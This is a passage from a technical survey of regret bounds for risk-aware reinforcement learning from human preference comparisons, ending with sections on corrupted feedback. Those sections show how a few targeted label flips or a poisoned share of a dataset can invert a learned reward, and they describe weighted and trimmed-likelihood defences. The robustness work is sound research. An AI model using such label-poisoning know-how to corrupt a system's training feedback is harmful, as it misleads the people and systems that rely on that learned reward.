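Because κ is a minimum, the largest possible reward difference sets it for all comparisons. Ni and Lai require the slope bound to hold for every trajectory and every permitted θ. If a designer allows for a collision penalty of up to 40, differences can reach 39 and κ is about 10⁻¹⁷, even if the true penalty is 10. Chen and colleagues let each step earn between 0 and 1, so their bound must cover differences up to H over H steps. With a logistic link, 1/κ is then about 57 for 4 steps and 22,000 for 10.

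Rescaling the returns doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues scale the return of a whole trajectory to between 0 and 1. Under the standard logistic link, a judge would then prefer the best possible trip to the worst only 73% of the time, but most people would prefer a trip without a collision more consistently than that. If the original returns span 10 points, the rescaled link has to be ten times as steep in the middle to preserve the same preferences, and it is still as flat as before at the ends.

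The ellipsoid requires far more data than the table suggests. With one unknown weight, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1/B² (Ni and Lai's choice), it takes about 1,500 comparisons to reach half a point when differences are at most 1, and about 1.7 million when they can reach 5. The count in the table grows like 1/κ, but the ellipsoid's count grows roughly like 1/κ². Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers to easy questions hardly vary, so the noise shrinks along with the slope, but the proof treats every label as equally noisy. It also uses a noise constant of 1, although 1/2 is enough for a binary label, and this alone raises the count about fourfold. None of this affects the estimate θ̂, which doesn't depend on κ when the labels are clean.

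### Choosing pairs to compare

A designer can avoid many uninformative comparisons by using trips of intermediate quality. A robot that wanders about for four steps and never delivers gets a return of −4. That is 3 points above a collision trip and 6 points below the street. Comparing the collision with the wandering trip, and the wandering trip with the street, takes about 9,500 answers in total to locate the collision to within half a point, against 125,000 for direct comparisons. (One recorded collision can appear in many comparisons, provided that the answers are independent.)

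If every trip is compared with the same reference, a reference with a middling return keeps 1/κ smallest. At the true weights, returns run from −7 to 3. With the street as reference, the largest difference in return is 9 and 1/κ is about 8,100. With the wandering trip as reference, the largest difference is 7 and 1/κ is about 1,100. If any two trips can be paired, the difference can reach 10, for which 1/κ is 22,000. Under a tail objective, the returns of bad trips matter most, which is a reason to pick a reference a little closer to them. Ni and Lai instead take any feasible trajectory as the reference, and Chen and colleagues generate it by running an arbitrary policy.

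### The least-squares alternative

Zhao and colleagues fit the reward in RA-PbRL by least squares. Their estimate r̂ minimises the sum of (σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) − O)², where τ and τ′ are the two trips in a comparison. Their confidence set keeps every reward model r′ with

Σ [σ(r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)) − σ(r′(τ) − r′(τ′))]² ≤ β_r,

where β_r is of order d log K + log(1/δ), leaving out how the features are scaled. In each episode they also drop any model that an earlier set excluded.

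This set measures distance in predicted probabilities rather than in weights, as the ellipsoid does. Collision penalties of 10 and 20 both stay in the set after millions of comparisons with the street because they predict nearly the same answers, while answers about clean yard trips quickly determine the value of a saved step. Constructing the set doesn't require κ, and a flat stretch of the link doesn't widen the set where comparisons are informative. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' set, which keeps every reward model whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum and doesn't require a linear reward.

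Least squares is harder to compute because the squared error is no longer convex once the predictions pass through a logistic curve, and it is almost flat at large differences. A search that starts from a difference of −9 will barely move even if half of the labels contradict it. The formula for β_r also leaves a constant unspecified, which the implementer has to choose. For a linear reward and a logistic link, the likelihood estimate seems the better default, perhaps with the ellipsoid replaced by the set that Chen and colleagues build from the likelihood.

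κ returns in RA-PbRL's analysis when the proof converts errors in probability into errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues call κ the Lipschitz coefficient of the link, which would be an upper limit on its slope. Their proof divides by κ², and that step needs a lower limit, because a small difference in probability implies a small difference in return only where the link is steep enough. With the standard logistic link and returns between 0 and 1 the slip is almost harmless, since 1/κ is 4 on the stated definition and 5 on the correct one. With a steeper link it could be off by a factor of thousands. A companion lemma, which supports the result for static objectives, makes the same conversion with no κ at all, so the factor is either missing or hidden in a constant.

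As printed, the lemma that divides by κ² also wrongly claims that the error in a feature's weight shrinks with the number of trips in which that feature is nonzero. Delivery is nonzero in every yard and street trip, yet comparing these trips never reveals its weight. The lemma would have to count only comparisons in which the two trips differ in that feature, and even that may not be enough, because errors in two weights can cancel out. The proof of the regret bound for nested objectives relies on this lemma, so it needs to be repaired.

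### Two fresh trips or a fixed reference

RA-PbRL compares the trips of two policies in each episode, while Ni and Lai compare one new trip with the fixed reference trajectory. With linear rewards, comparisons with a fixed reference can identify every reward difference that free pairing can, because the feature difference between any two trips equals the difference between their z vectors. A fixed reference can be less efficient, though, because it rules out direct comparisons between two similar trips that are both far from the reference. Running two policies also gives the learner twice as many trips per episode for estimating the transition probabilities, but the robot has to make the extra trips.

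The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in December 2023 runs an arbitrary policy once, before the first episode, stores the resulting trajectory, and compares every later trajectory with it. Zhao and colleagues object that the method selects a random reference trajectory, "causing an unavoidable linear strong nested CVaR regret". This description doesn't fit the published algorithm, because its reference stays fixed and is random only in that nobody chose its contents.

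The regret also doesn't have to be linear. Chen and colleagues count regret only for the policy the learner runs in each episode, and they prove that the total grows more slowly than K. The objection that regret must be linear makes sense under Zhao and colleagues' definition, which counts regret for both policies in a comparison. If the reference came from the yard policy, and every showing of it counted as another yard trip, the reference alone would add 4 points of CVaR regret per episode at α = 0.1. But showing someone a recording doesn't send a robot through the yard, so it would be fair to count the reference only if it had to be performed live each time, for instance because judges must watch both runs in person.

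Zhao and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, so they may be referring to a different draft. Their experiments also use the definition of regret that counts both policies. If they counted the reference policy as this competitor's second policy, that alone would make its regret curve rise linearly.

### Why the reference drops out

A fixed reference shifts every return by the same constant c, the reference's own return, which leaves the CVaR gaps between policies unchanged. The threshold formula shows why. For X − c it becomes

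b − (1/α) · E[(b − X + c)⁺] = (b + c) − (1/α) · E[((b + c) − X)⁺] − c.

Because b ranges over all thresholds, b + c does too, so the largest value is CVaR(X) − c. With the street as reference, the yard's CVaR at 0.1 falls from −2 to −4 and the street's from 2 to 0, so the gap is still 4. For nested CVaR, Chen and colleagues subtract the reference's reward at each step. This amount is also a constant, so it can be moved outside every CVaR in the recursion.

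The argument fails if the reference changes at random. If the learner subtracted the return of an independent yard trip each time, the street's CVaR would become −1 and the yard's −4.75, a gap of 3.75. RA-PbRL avoids this by using new pairs only to learn the reward, then evaluating each policy on its own returns.

Subtracting the reference also protects optimistic planning, in which the learner chooses a policy and the most favourable reward model in the confidence set together. A delivery weight of 60 instead of 6 raises the return of both routes by 54 points and is consistent with all the answers. Without a reference, the learner would adopt such a model and greatly overestimate every policy, but subtracting the reference cancels the 54 points.

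### What the assumptions cost

If a relevant feature is missing, the learner can underestimate tail risk. Suppose half of the clean yard trips include a near miss that operators mind as much as losing 2 points, and no feature records it. Relative to the street, those trips are worth −1 and the other clean trips 1. Judges then prefer a clean yard trip exactly half of the time, so the learner fits a difference of 0, which is the correct average but misses the variation between trips. At α = 0.5, the yard's true CVaR is 0.2, but the learned CVaR is 1.1. More data narrows the confidence set around the wrong value.

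To guard against omissions, a designer can give every combination of step, state and action its own feature. Ni and Lai note that these features can represent any additive reward. With 20 states, 4 actions and 4 steps, there are d = 320 features, most of which will seldom appear in a comparison.

The link function has to be right at the extremes, where there is least evidence about it. If a judge answers at random on 10% of questions, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a learner that expects Bradley-Terry answers will greatly underestimate how bad a collision is. A link that allows for these random answers removes the bias but requires far more data. Estimating the collision's reward to within half a point by comparing it directly with the street takes about 60 million answers instead of 125,000, because the slope is still tiny and the noise no longer shrinks with it. For such a judge,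 the ellipsoid's pessimistic dependence on 1/κ² is realistic. Using the wandering trip as a stepping stone reduces the number of answers to about 180,000, so careful pairing matters even more when judges sometimes answer at random.

Additivity matters less at this stage than in planning. Ni and Lai's estimator uses only the total z of each trip, so it would work just as well with features of whole trajectories. For example, an extra penalty for blocking the same gate twice would need only one more feature and its weight.

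## Regret guarantees with uncorrupted comparisons

A confidence set describes the learner's remaining uncertainty, and a regret bound limits how much performance the learner can lose because of that uncertainty. The bounds in this section assume that the link function gives the probability of every label, so labels can be wrong by chance but nobody has tampered with them.

### The proof pattern for average reward

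The risk-aware results build on earlier work on average reward, especially PbOP, an algorithm that Xiaoyu Chen and others published in 2022. Zhao and colleagues name PbOP as the main inspiration for RA-PbRL, and they take from it a bound on how much learning the transitions adds to regret and the proof of one lower bound. The underlying argument is much older than PbOP, and the delivery robot example is enough to illustrate it.

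Suppose the robot knows that the street is worth 2 but is unsure about the yard. After n yard trips, with high probability, its estimate of the yard's value is off by at most c/√n. An optimistic robot assumes the yard has the highest value in that range and takes it only if this value exceeds 2. While the true value stays in the range, the robot can't abandon a yard that is better than the street. If the robot takes a yard that is worse, the yard's true value is below 2 and its optimistic value is above 2. Both are in the range, so the robot loses at most the range's width, 2c/√n, compared with taking the street. Over K episodes, the widths add up to less than 4c√K.

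With c = 20 and the true CVaR gap of 4, the robot stops using the yard after 100 trips, for a regret of 400. The general bound for 10,000 episodes is 8,000 because it must also hold when the yard is only slightly worse than the street. With a gap of 0.4, the robot could keep using the yard for all 10,000 episodes, for a regret of 4,000.

With d reward features, a trip also narrows the range for other trips that share its features. For a trip whose features differ from the reference by z, the range of possible rewards has width at most 2β‖z‖_{M⁻¹}, where β and M are the radius and matrix of the confidence ellipsoid. A standard inequality, which Ni and Lai also use, limits how often the learner can meet a poorly known direction:

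Σ min(1, κ‖z_k‖²_{M⁻¹}) ≤ 2d log(1 + κK/(λd)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths then sum to roughly β√(dK/κ). Since β is about √(d/κ), the total is of order d√K/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For nonlinear models, the eluder dimension replaces d. A new query is independent of earlier ones at scale ε if two models' predictions can be close on all the earlier queries (with squared differences that sum to at most ε²) but differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each query is independent of those before it. With d linear features, it is d up to a logarithmic factor.

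The difference between two policies' mean returns is the average difference between the returns of their trips, and the judge's answers are about such differences. Tail objectives such as CVaR lack this direct link. CVaR depends mainly on bad trips, while most comparisons involve ordinary ones, so the risk-aware proofs must account for the mismatch.

### Nested CVaR with a fixed reference

Chen and colleagues prove such a bound for nested CVaR. Their algorithm, ICVaR-HF, keeps one confidence set for the rewards and one for the transitions. In each episode, it looks for the reward model that gives the highest nested CVaR relative to the fixed reference trajectory, assuming the most favourable transitions at every step. It then runs the corresponding policy once, asks the judge to compare the resulting trajectory with the reference, and updates both sets.

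The transition set is unusual because the algorithm builds it by fitting expected shortfalls, which a CVaR planner needs, rather than the probability of every next state. For each state and action in the trajectory, the algorithm finds the threshold at which the remaining transition models' predictions of the expected shortfall differ most. It then fits the models to the shortfall observed at that threshold. The learner therefore uses its data to estimate the quantity the planner needs, which matters when there are too many states to enumerate.

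With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the regret is at most of order

√(K H³ / α^(H+1)) · (√(H · D_P) + √(D_R / κ)),

again without logarithms. D_P describes how hard the transitions are to learn. It is the eluder dimension of the expected values that the transition models predict, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class to within 1/K. D_R is a similar product for the reward models. The slope bound κ affects only the reward term.

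If the transition probabilities are linear in d_P known features and the rewards in d features, D_P is about d_P² and D_R about d². The general bound is loose for small problems. A table with 20 states and 4 actions needs 1,600 transition features, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier bound for tables with known rewards, of order √(S²AH³K/α^(H+1)). For this table with 4 steps, the earlier bound is about 80 times smaller than the transition term of the general bound.

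The reward term grows like 1/√κ, whereas the ellipsoid argument gives 1/κ. For 10 steps, this reduces the factor from 22,000 to about 150. The improvement is plausible for a logistic link, because the likelihood accounts for how little the answers to easy questions vary. But it can't hold for every symmetric link whose slope is at least κ, as Chen and colleagues claim it does. If the link is a straight line with a small slope κ, all answers are close to coin flips, and after K comparisons a learner can't detect reward differences much smaller than 1/(κ√K). When two options differ by about that much, the learner may choose the wrong one in a constant fraction of episodes, so a regret of order √K/κ is unavoidable. For links other than the logistic, 1/κ is the safer assumption.

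### Where the exponential factor comes from

At a single step, an error of g in an expected shortfall can change CVaR by g/α. By the last step, the nested objective may also have multiplied the probability of a state by 1/α at each of the H − 1 earlier random steps. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts this second factor under a square root, so the total is

(1/α) · α^(−(H−1)/2) = α^(−(H+1)/2).

With α = 0.1 this is about 316 for 4 steps and 316,000 for 10.

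For episodes of 10 steps, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Even if the bracket with D_P and D_R equalled 1 and there were no hidden constants, the regret bound would be 10 million times √K. Each step earns at most 1, so regret can never exceed 10 per episode, and the theorem improves on that limit only after a trillion episodes. With 4 steps, the same calculation gives 400,000 episodes.

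A better proof could not remove most of this factor. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with linear transitions in which every learner has an expected regret of at least order

d_P · √(K / α^(H−1)).

A decision can strongly affect nested CVaR even if the learner rarely faces it. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions in a state it reaches only after three unlucky events, each with probability 10%, so it gets there in one episode in a thousand. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 can still give this state all of the weight, because it averages only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step. After K episodes, the robot has about K/1,000 observations of the choice and can't detect a difference much smaller than √(1,000/K). If it is wrong by that amount in every episode, its regret is √(1,000 · K), about 32√K. Each further unlucky event multiplies this regret by √10.

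The lower bound holds even when the rewards are known, so more comparisons or more reliable judges would not help. A simulator that can start episodes in the rare state would help, because the learner would no longer have to wait to reach that state by chance. An objective with fewer random steps or a larger α would also help.

The corresponding upper bound with known rewards is of order √((d_P²H⁴ + d_P H⁶)K/α^(H+1)). This lower bound has the same dependence on K and d_P, but the two differ by a factor of at least 1,000 at α = 0.1 and H = 10, although the abstract describes the lower bound as matching.

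### RA-PbRL step by step

RA-PbRL handles static and nested objectives with the same procedure:

1. Start with every reward and transition model still possible. Run two arbitrary policies and ask the judge which trip was better.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from all trips so far.
3. For a state and action tried n times, keep only transition models whose next-state probabilities differ from the estimate by at most √(2S log(2KHSA/δ)/n) in total.
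4. Fit the reward by least squares and keep the reward models that predict similar answers on past pairs.
5. Keep a policy if, against each rival, it does at least as well under some remaining model.
6. From the remaining policies, pick the pair whose values could differ most under some remaining model.
7. Run both, record the judge's answer and the visits, and go back to step 2.

For the delivery robot, the algorithm eliminates the yard at step 5 once every remaining model ranks it below the street. It then pairs the street with itself and stops accumulating regret.

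The formula printed for step 2 is wrong. It minimises the squared probability of the next states that the learner observed, so it would pick a model that makes those states as unlikely as possible. An implementer should use observed frequencies instead. Step 3 is correct, but with 20 states, 4 actions, 4 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it rules out nothing until the learner has tried an action about 190 times in the same state.

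Steps 5 and 6 replace PbOP's exploration bonus, an extra reward for uncertainty that Zhao and colleagues consider difficult to calculate for risk objectives. The two steps also adapt the optimism argument to two policies. Let D be the value of the first policy in the chosen pair minus that of the second. As long as the true model is among the remaining models, the best policy is among the remaining policies. Step 6 therefore ensures that D is at least as large as the true regret of either policy in the pair under some remaining model. Step 5 ensures that D is zero or negative under another. The two values of D thus differ by at least the regret of either policy, and running the pair produces data about that difference.

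The printed proof for static objectives skips this argument. It measures uncertainty along trajectories of the best policy, which the learner may never have run, and does not use step 6. The theorem does not follow without that step, though the gap looks easy to fill.

### RA-PbRL's bounds after correction

For static objectives, the printed upper bound is of order

L_G · S²A · H^(3/2) · √K + L_G · d · √K.

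L_G is the steepest slope of the objective's weighting function. For CVaR it equals 1/α, so α = 0.1 contributes a factor of 10 regardless of the number of steps. The second term should also include a factor of 1/κ, which is missing from its supporting lemma.

For nested objectives, the printed bound is of order

L_G · H^(3/2) · SA · √(K/ω) + (ρ/κ) · d · √(1/ω_f).

Here ω is the smallest probability with which any policy reaches a state at some step, ignoring states it can't reach. ω_f is the corresponding minimum probability that a reward feature is nonzero, and ρ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero feature value. As printed, the theorem doesn't exclude features that a policy never produces. For example, the street never leads to a collision, so ω_f would be zero and the bound infinite. A lemma in the appendix does exclude such cases.

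The second term is also missing a factor that grows with √K. Without this factor, learning the reward from noisy answers would add only logarithmic regret, however long the run. The mistake is visible in the appendix, which gives the same formula. The Cauchy–Schwarz step there produces a product of three square roots, but the next line omits the first, which contains a sum over all K episodes and can be as large as √(dK). Restoring it changes the reward term to (ρ/κ) · d^(3/2) · √(K/ω_f). This corrected term is still provisional because it relies on the faulty lemma about the weights of individual features.

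The nested bound has no power of 1/α that grows with H, but it can still be very large. Chen and colleagues limit the extra weight on a state by the most that nested CVaR could apply, α^(−(H−1)). Zhao and colleagues limit it by 1/ω, since no state can have a weighted probability above 1. The second limit gives a better bound if every reachable state is fairly common. If the rarest has probability 1%, the bound includes a factor of √(1/ω) = 10, against about 32,000 for α^(−(H−1)/2) at α = 0.1 and H = 10. But a harmless state that some policy reaches once in a billion trips makes the bound useless, even though the state has no effect on any sensible choice.

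Rare states also add a term to the regret bound that the theorem omits because it doesn't grow with K. The term arises because the proof allows for the largest possible loss in states that the learner has hardly visited. In the appendix, it is (8SAH² log(HSA/δ) + 10SAH²)/ω, or about 100 million for the small table above with a rarest state of probability 0.001. Regret can't exceed 2 per episode on the paper's scale, so here too the guarantee is no tighter than that limit for the first 50 million episodes.

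Zhao and colleagues give two lower bounds. For nested objectives, regret is at least of order min(√(AK/ω), √(AK/ω_f)) times the reward scale. The proof uses two examples, each a chain of unlikely events that ends in a choice. In the first, the learner also jumps from the start to the worst final state with probability above α. The worst α fraction of outcomes at the first step then consists entirely of that state, so every policy has the same nested CVaR and no learner has any regret. Removing the jump fixes the example.

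In the second example, the best action can lead to a final state that no other action reaches. The learner sees the final state, so it can identify this action without any comparisons, but the proof counts only the information in the judge's answers. If the learner doesn't know which final state is better, a bound of order √(K/ω_f) seems recoverable, but without the factor √A.

The lower bound for static objectives is (S²A + d)√K, and its only proof is a remark that PbOP's argument carries over. At α = 1, where static CVaR is the mean, Ni and Lai prove an upper bound whose largest terms are d√K/κ and HS√(AK). Even with a separate reward feature for each step, state and action, so that d = HSA, this upper bound grows only linearly in S. The lower bound grows with S², so it would exceed the upper bound when there are many states. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the two results use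 different queries and the lower-bound theorem is stated for RA-PbRL rather than for every learner. But sampling two trajectories per episode should make transitions easier to learn, so the S² in the lower bound is probably a mistake, and the bound isn't good evidence that RA-PbRL is close to optimal.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues compare RA-PbRL with PbOP and ICVaR-HF on a tabular problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, running 50 trials at each of α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. RA-PbRL's regret grows linearly at first and then levels off, and they report that it ends up well below that of the other two. Regret varies more between trials at smaller α and is lower at larger α. They attribute the lower regret partly to riskier behaviour finding useful policies, but it would also be expected from their bound, since 1/α falls from 20 to 2.5.

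The comparison shows less than it seems to, because it confirms that a learner does better on the objective it was built for. PbOP maximises the average, so in the delivery example it would settle on the yard and keep adding CVaR regret, however efficiently it learned. ICVaR-HF optimises nested CVaR, so it is a poor competitor on static regret. Counting both policies in each comparison may also penalise it for its fixed reference policy. A static-CVaR learner that sees the rewards would be a more informative baseline, because the difference would show how much regret is added by learning from comparisons.

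The second experiment uses Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run forward. The baselines are PbOP and TRC, a CVaR method for safe reinforcement learning. Training runs for 100 cycles, each with 100 episodes of 1,000 time steps followed by gradient descent. This gives 10,000 preferences, all simulated from the total reward. The researchers report that RA-PbRL again has the lowest regret.

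This version keeps very little of the analysed algorithm. It uses linear functions, fitted by gradient descent, for the transitions, the reward and the policy. It doesn't maintain a set of surviving policies or search exactly for the most informative pair. All that remains of the confidence sets is a rule that undoes an update if the parameters have moved further than the theory allows. The learner updates once every 100 episodes instead of after every answer.

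The training target, which the paper describes as CVaR computed over the preferences, is also questionable. Taken literally, this would give the lowest possible score to any policy that loses at least a fraction α of its comparisons, no matter how badly it loses them, although CVaR is supposed to measure how bad the worst runs are. Computing regret also requires the value of the best policy, which nobody knows exactly for Half-Cheetah, and the paper doesn't explain what the researchers used instead. The experiment suggests that some risk-aware heuristic can work with continuous states, but it doesn't test the theorems.

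### Static CVaR with a fixed reference

RA-PbRL's static bound has a factor of 1/α on the reward term, and a fixed reference with known transitions allows a better bound. Ni and Lai build on CVaR-HF-P2R, an earlier protocol for static CVaR that also uses a fixed reference and clean labels. They say the guarantee of CVaR-HF-P2R concerns sample and query complexity, which are the numbers of episodes and comparisons the learner needs to find a good policy.

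Such a guarantee doesn't cover what happens during learning. If a robot practises with dummies in an empty yard, only the final policy matters, so sample complexity is the right measure, but if it learns on real deliveries, the right measure is regret. A regret bound of c√K implies a sample bound, because a policy picked at random from the run has an expected gap of c/√K, which falls below ε after c²/ε² episodes. The reverse doesn't hold, because a learner can explore recklessly before it settles on a good policy.

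With one comparison per episode and no flipped labels, Ni and Lai themselves bound regret by order (d/κ)√(K/α).

### The price of risk aversion

The table lists the upper bounds with the corrections above, omitting constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The 1/√κ in the second row can be relied on only for a logistic link.

| Result | Objective | Query | Main assumptions | Rate | Regret counts |
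|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ICVaR-L | Nested CVaR | None | Known rewards, linear transitions | √((d_P²H⁴ + d_P H⁶)K/α^(H+1)) | One policy |
| Chen and colleagues, ICVaR-HF | Nested CVaR | New trip against fixed reference | Known model classes, rewards add up over steps | √(KH³/α^(H+1)) · (√(H·D_P) + √(D_R/κ)) | One policy |
| Zhao and colleagues, nested | Nested quantile objectives | Two new trips | Finite table, known trajectory features, exact planner | L_G·H^(3/2)·SA·√(K/ω) + (ρ/κ)·d^(3/2)·√(K/ω_f) | Both policies |
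| Zhao and colleagues, static | Static quantile objectives | Two new trips | As above | L_G·S²A·H^(3/2)·√K + L_G·d·√K/κ | Both policies |
| Ni and Lai, known transitions | Static CVaR | New trip against fixed reference | Additive linear reward, exact planner | (d/κ)·√(K/α) | One policy |
| Ni and Lai, unknown transitions | Static CVaR | New trip against fixed reference | As above, finite table | (d/κ)·√(K/α) + (H/α)·S·√(AK) | One policy |

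At α = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor α^(−(H+1)/2) for nested CVaR is about 316,000, while 1/√α for static CVaR is about 3.2. The ratio of about 100,000 doesn't measure how much harder nested CVaR is to learn, because one bound limits gaps in nested CVaR and the other limits gaps in static CVaR, and a policy can be optimal for one but not the other. The reward scales also differ, since Chen and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step and Ni and Lai normalise the total reward of an episode.

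The static factor of 3.2 also assumes known transitions, while the nested factor includes the regret from learning them. When the transitions are unknown, the regret bound for static CVaR has a term with a factor of 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1. This is because an error in the probability of a bad outcome can shift CVaR ten times as much as the mean, as with the collision rate earlier.

The regret bound for nested CVaR looks worse than the one for static CVaR mainly because the nested objective is far more cautious at the same α. Nested CVaR applies α at every step, so its caution compounds. Over nine random steps at α = 0.1, it can multiply the probability of a trip by a billion, while static CVaR can multiply it by only 10. A designer who wants to limit the total to 10 would set the nested level to about 0.77 per step, and the factor α^(−(H+1)/2) in the regret bound would then be about 4.

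A small factor doesn't guarantee a useful bound, either. For static CVaR, the full formula in Ni and Lai, including its constants, falls below the trivial limit only after nearly 4 million episodes. This calculation assumes known transitions, three features, returns within 1 point of the reference, a logistic link, α = 0.1 and a 5% failure probability for each of the formula's three events.

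## Ways human feedback goes wrong, and defences for average reward

The regret bounds so far assume that every label follows the link function. When some labels don't, a designer needs an error model, which specifies how many labels can be wrong, by how much, and whether someone chooses which ones. Each defence below has a guarantee under one such model, and for most of them the designer must supply a number, such as the maximum number of false labels. The defences optimise average return rather than CVaR, except where noted.

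### Fifty wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose the robot can also cut across the customer's lawn. This takes three steps instead of the street's four, but operators mind the damage as much as losing 3 points, so a lawn trip is worth 2 points less than a street trip. The designer has 1,000 comparisons between the street trip and another trip. In 950, the other trip is one step shorter and stays off the lawn, and in 50 it crosses the lawn. Bradley-Terry judges prefer the shorter trip in about 695 of the 950, and the street to the lawn in about 44 of the 50.

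Now let 50 of the 1,000 labels be wrong. The table gives the expected fit for different placements of the errors.

| Labels | Value of a saved step | Lawn trip relative to street |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | −2 |
| 50 errors scattered at random | 0.89 | −1.7 |
| 50 errors, all on saved steps | 0.75 | −2 |
| 50 errors, all on the lawn | 1 | 2 |

Scattered errors affect only two or three of the lawn labels and shift the lawn's estimate by 0.3, which is less than the standard error of about 0.44 that the estimate has even with 50 correct answers. When all the errors fall on the lawn, the estimate changes sign. The robot then drives across every lawn it can and loses 2 points per trip compared with the street.

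The overall error rate is 5% in all three corrupted rows, so it is a poor predictor of the damage. The damage depends on the share of wrong answers among those that involve the feature, which is 5% for the lawn in one case and 100% in another. Just 20 of the attacker's 50 errors are enough to make the lawn look slightly better than the street. Errors can also cluster without an attacker, for example if one contractor labels all the lawn clips and misreads the instructions.

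### Random mistakes

In the simplest model, each label flips with the same probability q, whatever the trips and whatever happened to other labels. This fits a tired annotator who sometimes presses the wrong key. The recorded answer then favours a given trip with probability

q + (1 − 2q) · σ(difference in return).

This is also a valid link function, since it rises with the difference and gives equal trips a 50% chance each. The defence is to use it in the estimator instead of σ. With q = 0.05, this brings the scattered row of the table back to 1 and −2, apart from sampling error.

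The new link is 1 − 2q times as steep as the old one, so any theorem that requires only a bound on the slope still holds, with (1 − 2q)κ in place of κ. Ni and Lai's bound for average reward with known transitions is of order d√K/κ, so it grows by 11% at q = 0.05 and doubles at q = 0.25, and at q = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

The designer has to know q. If the assumed value is too low, the learner underestimates large differences, as in the earlier example of slips on collision comparisons.

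### A limited number of adversarial flips

A disgruntled operator with access to the labelling tool might want the robots to ruin lawns, but changing too many answers would attract attention. We can model this operator as an adversary with a flip budget. The adversary sees both options and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse at most C answers in the whole run.

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) defend against this adversary in a setting with no transitions. In each round the learner sees a context, such as the customer's address, picks two options, both of which count towards regret, and observes which one the judge prefers.

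Their estimator is the one described earlier for linear rewards, except that each comparison gets a weight

w = min(1, u / ‖z‖_{M⁻¹}).

Here z and M are as before, except that M now counts each comparison by its weight. Comparisons in familiar directions keep their full weight, and the rest count for less. The threshold u determines how familiar a direction must be for its comparisons to keep full weight.

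The weights limit the effect of a flip. Reversing one label changes the estimator's gradient by w · z, and this change is at most u in the norm that determines the ellipsoid's radius, so C flips add at most uC to the radius. Di and colleagues set u = √d/(C√κ), which makes this bound √(d/κ), about as large as the ordinary noise term. The ellipsoid still contains the true weights and is only modestly wider than it would be without flips.

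The price is slower learning in unfamiliar directions. If β is the radius, the regret in a round with reduced weight is at most 2β‖z‖_{M⁻¹}, which equals (2β/u) · w‖z‖²_{M⁻¹}. By the inequality that limits how often a learner can meet a poorly known direction, the weighted squares add up to order d/κ. Since β/u is of order C, these rounds cost about dC/κ in total. Rounds with full weight cost d√K/κ, as they would without an adversary. The total is

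d√K/κ + dC/κ,

ignoring logarithms. Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for general link functions.

The harm from the flips is a separate term because the learner can keep asking after the adversary runs out of flips. To keep the lawn looking as good as the street, the operator must reverse about 38% of lawn answers. A budget of 50 flips therefore lasts about 130 lawn trips, after which honest answers start to outweigh the false ones.

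For the logistic link, a second algorithm estimates the slope at each comparison instead of using the worst case κ everywhere. This removes 1/κ from the term that grows with √K but not from the term with C, because the adversary can use its flips on comparisons where the link is nearly flat.

If the real number of flips exceeds the assumed C, the theorem guarantees only regret of order K, which is no protection. A sensible default is C = √K, or 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, because the added term then has the same order as the ordinary one. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 result by He and others that a learner with near-optimal regret on clean labels cannot also keep regret sublinear once C reaches a large enough multiple of √K. Ni and Lai adapt the same weights to CVaR.

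### A corrupted share of a fixed dataset

A company that buys a finished set of comparisons can't outlast an attacker by asking new questions. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can inspect N comparisons and alter up to a fraction ε of them, changing the labels, the recorded trips or both. This model also covers batches where some paid annotators let a script answer for them.

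The defence first filters out suspicious feature vectors, because the attacker may have changed the trips as well as the labels. It then fits the reward weights with a trimmed likelihood, which means choosing the weights together with the (1 − ε)N comparisons that are most likely under those weights. In practice, the algorithm fits the weights, drops the εN least likely labels, refits, and repeats until the improvement is small. Finally, it plans with a method for fixed datasets that tolerates corrupted records.

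Trimming works when false labels conflict with many genuine ones about the same features, but it would fail in the lawn example. With all 50 lawn labels reversed, the best-fitting subset keeps the 44 that favour the lawn and drops the six that favour the street, along with 44 genuine labels about saved steps.

The theorem rules this case out with a condition on the data, ξ ≥ 5ε. The number ξ measures how much the compared trips differ in the direction where they differ least. If feature vectors have length at most 1, a feature that differs in only 5% of comparisons makes ξ at most 0.2, and 5ε is 0.25. When the condition holds and N is large, the policy's average return falls short of the best by order

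(H³ + √(Hd)) · ε/ξ,

where d now counts the features of each step. This leaves out a factor that grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε and another that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors. More data doesn't reduce the shortfall, because the attacker's share grows with the dataset.

These factors can make the bound large. For H = 4, d = 2, ε = 0.05, ξ = 0.25, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the part of the bound due to errors in the reward is about 84 times an unspecified constant, while two returns can differ by at most 6. The theorem shows how the loss scales with ε, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for a policy trained on data with 5% false labels.

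Mandal and colleagues also relax the condition, requiring the data to cover only the directions that matter for a good policy. The shortfall then grows like ε^(1/4), or like √ε under a related condition and with a planner that also returns gradients. At ε = 0.01 these are 0.32 and 0.1, before factors of H and d. Every version of the algorithm takes ε as an input. If ε is set too low, some false labels can remain after trimming and the theorem no longer applies. If it is set too high, the algorithm discards honest minority answers, which makes differences between trips look larger than they are.

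R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keeps all the labels but limits the influence of each. The error model is that a few comparisons contain arbitrary outliers, such as an untrained annotator who rewards a robot for finishing quickly and overlooks the damage. R³M adds an adjustable number δ to the return difference in each comparison and penalises the sum of these numbers with strength λ. For fixed rewards, the best value is

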